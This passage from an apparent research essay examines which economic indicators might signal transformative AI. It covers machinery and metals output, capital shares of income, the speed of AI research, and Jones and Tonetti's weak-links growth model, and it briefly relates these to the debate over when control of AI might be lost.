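Growth in the leading countries had already begun to change, which weakens the historical comparison. The Maddison Project estimates that Britain's population grew 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. A careful observer would have found some warning in British figures that was absent from world figures. Christiano also objected to the comparison, and Kokotajlo wrote in a later review of his own essay that he took the objection seriously.

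Christiano still expected growth to speed up before control was lost. He argued that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could use each generation to speed up the economy months or years before a much better one appeared. On this view, AI capable of producing 50 percent growth would probably arrive years before AI capable of producing 100 percent. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his mind. In a reply to the essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett supported Kokotajlo by citing the history of general-purpose technologies, which usually spread well before they raise productivity and can even lower it at first.

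The long lags for steam, electricity and computers support Kokotajlo on the timing of growth. They are weak evidence about when a loss of control would happen, since none of those technologies could act on its own. His argument also gives observers no measure to watch. It is a good reason not to be reassured by ordinary GDP growth, but it does not make such growth a sign of danger.

### Machinery, metals and electricity

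If machines could replace all human labour, the industries that make machines should grow first and fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast, using input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. It covers 398 American industries and accounts for how much equipment each one needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

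Which level would show transformative AI first depends on how quickly equipment can reproduce itself. If $100 of machinery can make $60 of new machinery a year after replacing what wears out, and its owners reinvest everything, the stock grows 60 percent a year and doubles in about a year and a half. This doesn't happen today because there wouldn't be enough workers to run the new machines. A humanoid robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 of work an hour, almost without stopping, would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Such robots currently cost a few hundred thousand dollars and lack the dexterity and intelligence for most jobs.

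The table shows how long output would take to double if factories ran around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance. Each row adds a complication to the one above:

| | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.8 years |
| Owners must pay for robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.0 years |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 1.2 years |
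| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The last row shows that even an economy with all these obstacles would grow far faster than Christiano's four-year threshold requires. But the whole calculation starts from full automation, and most economists' slow forecasts amount to a prediction that full automation will not happen soon. The calculation does not test that prediction. Its use here is to identify which industries would expand:

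| | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

Machinery's share would rise sixteenfold, while data centres would remain a tiny industry. The boom of 2024–26 has been mostly in data centres and their chips, so it does not look like the start of this expansion. In similar modelling that starts from today's American economy, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while output of electricity and other utilities takes roughly two to four years to double, even without construction delays. Machinery orders would therefore give an earlier signal than power generation.

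Demand for machinery also surges in wars and ordinary investment booms. The British railway boom of the 1840s needed huge amounts of iron, but it did not produce machines that could build other machines without workers. Electricity demand is an even weaker test, since data centres raise it whether or not AI replaces any workers. American output figures would also miss the early growth if the robots and machine tools came from Asian factories.

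The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore also tracks how close industries are to doing without labour. It calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital, including capital at the firms that supply its maker. Suppose a company sells a machine for $1. It pays 50 cents to the owners of its capital, 20 cents to its workers and 30 cents for parts. If 40 percent of the price of the parts goes to capital, that adds 12 cents, for a total of 62 cents. If the total reached 100 cents, the machine would be made without paid human work anywhere in the supply chain.

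In electronics this share was flat or slightly falling in July 2026. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. These figures are evidence against the idea that American industry is close to reproducing itself without workers. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because chip makers could also raise it by charging more during a shortage, since profits usually count as payment to capital.

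Consumption figures could lag well behind any of these. In one case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can make more machines without people, but making consumer goods still takes workers. If the stock of machines grew 30 percent a year and capital earned a third of income in the consumer industries, consumption would grow only 10 percent a year, and labour's share of income in those industries would not fall. They treat this as a special case, but it shows why slow growth in consumption would not rule out very fast growth in machinery.

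### The speed of AI research

AI companies are the first heavy users of their own products, so automation might speed up AI research before it affects any other industry. But in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

Writing code faster speeds up research only as much as the other steps allow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 writing code and 60 running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 60 days, and research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

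The evaluation group METR found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–25. This finding and DeepMind's can both be true, since they concern different companies and different measures.

One good discovery or a much larger training run can make loss fall faster for a while, so a faster fall does not mean that research has sped up by the same factor. It would show that AI was speeding up its own improvement only if it continued while AI companies' spending on staff and computers grew no faster than before. Outsiders can rarely check this because the companies choose what to publish and when, so a real acceleration could stay hidden for months.

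Even a lasting acceleration might not transform the economy. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. It could speed up growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but limits on the research process could hold growth down.

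### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) explains how one industry could become almost infinitely productive without raising national output much. It treats production as a chain of necessary tasks, so output depends heavily on the weakest links. A post on the Conversable Economist blog about a related essay by Jones, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), compares the economy to a car in which some parts could probably handle 300 miles an hour but others limit its speed.

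Suppose AI makes a group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, then

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. When a task becomes 1 percent cheaper compared with other tasks, firms use about σ percent more of it compared with them. If σ is below 1, the extra use does not make up for the lower price, so the task's share of spending shrinks as it improves. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 percent. The table shows how much depends on σ:

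| | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All work done at a computer, a third of GDP | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Computers are the best evidence that σ is below 1. In a January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Firms were using far more computing power but paying a smaller share of their income for it. Total factor productivity in the computer industry grew 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with 1.2 percent a year in American business as a whole since 1950.

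A supplier industry's contribution to national growth is its productivity growth multiplied by its Domar weight, the ratio of its sales to GDP, so the contribution is limited if falling prices shrink that ratio. If an industry's sales are worth 2 percent of GDP and its productivity grows 25 percent a year, it adds 0.5 percentage points a year to national growth. If its prices fall so fast that its sales shrink to 1 percent of GDP, the same productivity growth adds only 0.25 points. A real boom in software or AI research can therefore happen without transforming the national economy.

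The calculation probably understates the gains for two reasons. It holds everything outside the automated tasks fixed, but people who no longer had to write reports or software could move to other work and raise output there. It also covers only one group of tasks, while AI and robots might go on to automate the rest.

Jones and Tonetti address the second problem with a model in which automation produces new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If every industry's machines improve as fast as the computer industry's did, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always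 need people. American labour productivity has grown 2 to 2.5 percent a year since 2022, which is much closer to the slow case.

In the slow case, economy-wide figures would be almost useless for telling where AI was heading. In the model, growth eventually becomes explosive if machines come to do everything and very slow if people must always do a few tasks, but the growth figures look the same in both cases for the first 75 years. In a third version, growth keeps accelerating while capital's share of income settles at about 37 percent, so a steady capital share would not rule out a transformation either.

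These forecasts are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti, who describe their paper as preliminary, used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each decade. When they halve the estimated rate of automation, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The model also allows disagreement about how soon AI will automate the difficult tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent because automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the divide between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Data on past automation cannot settle the disagreement, because no earlier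 technology could learn nearly every task.

Weak links may delay AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link can break a whole chain, whereas large gains require strengthening nearly all the links. Someone using an AI with superhuman software skills could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before those skills added much to GDP.
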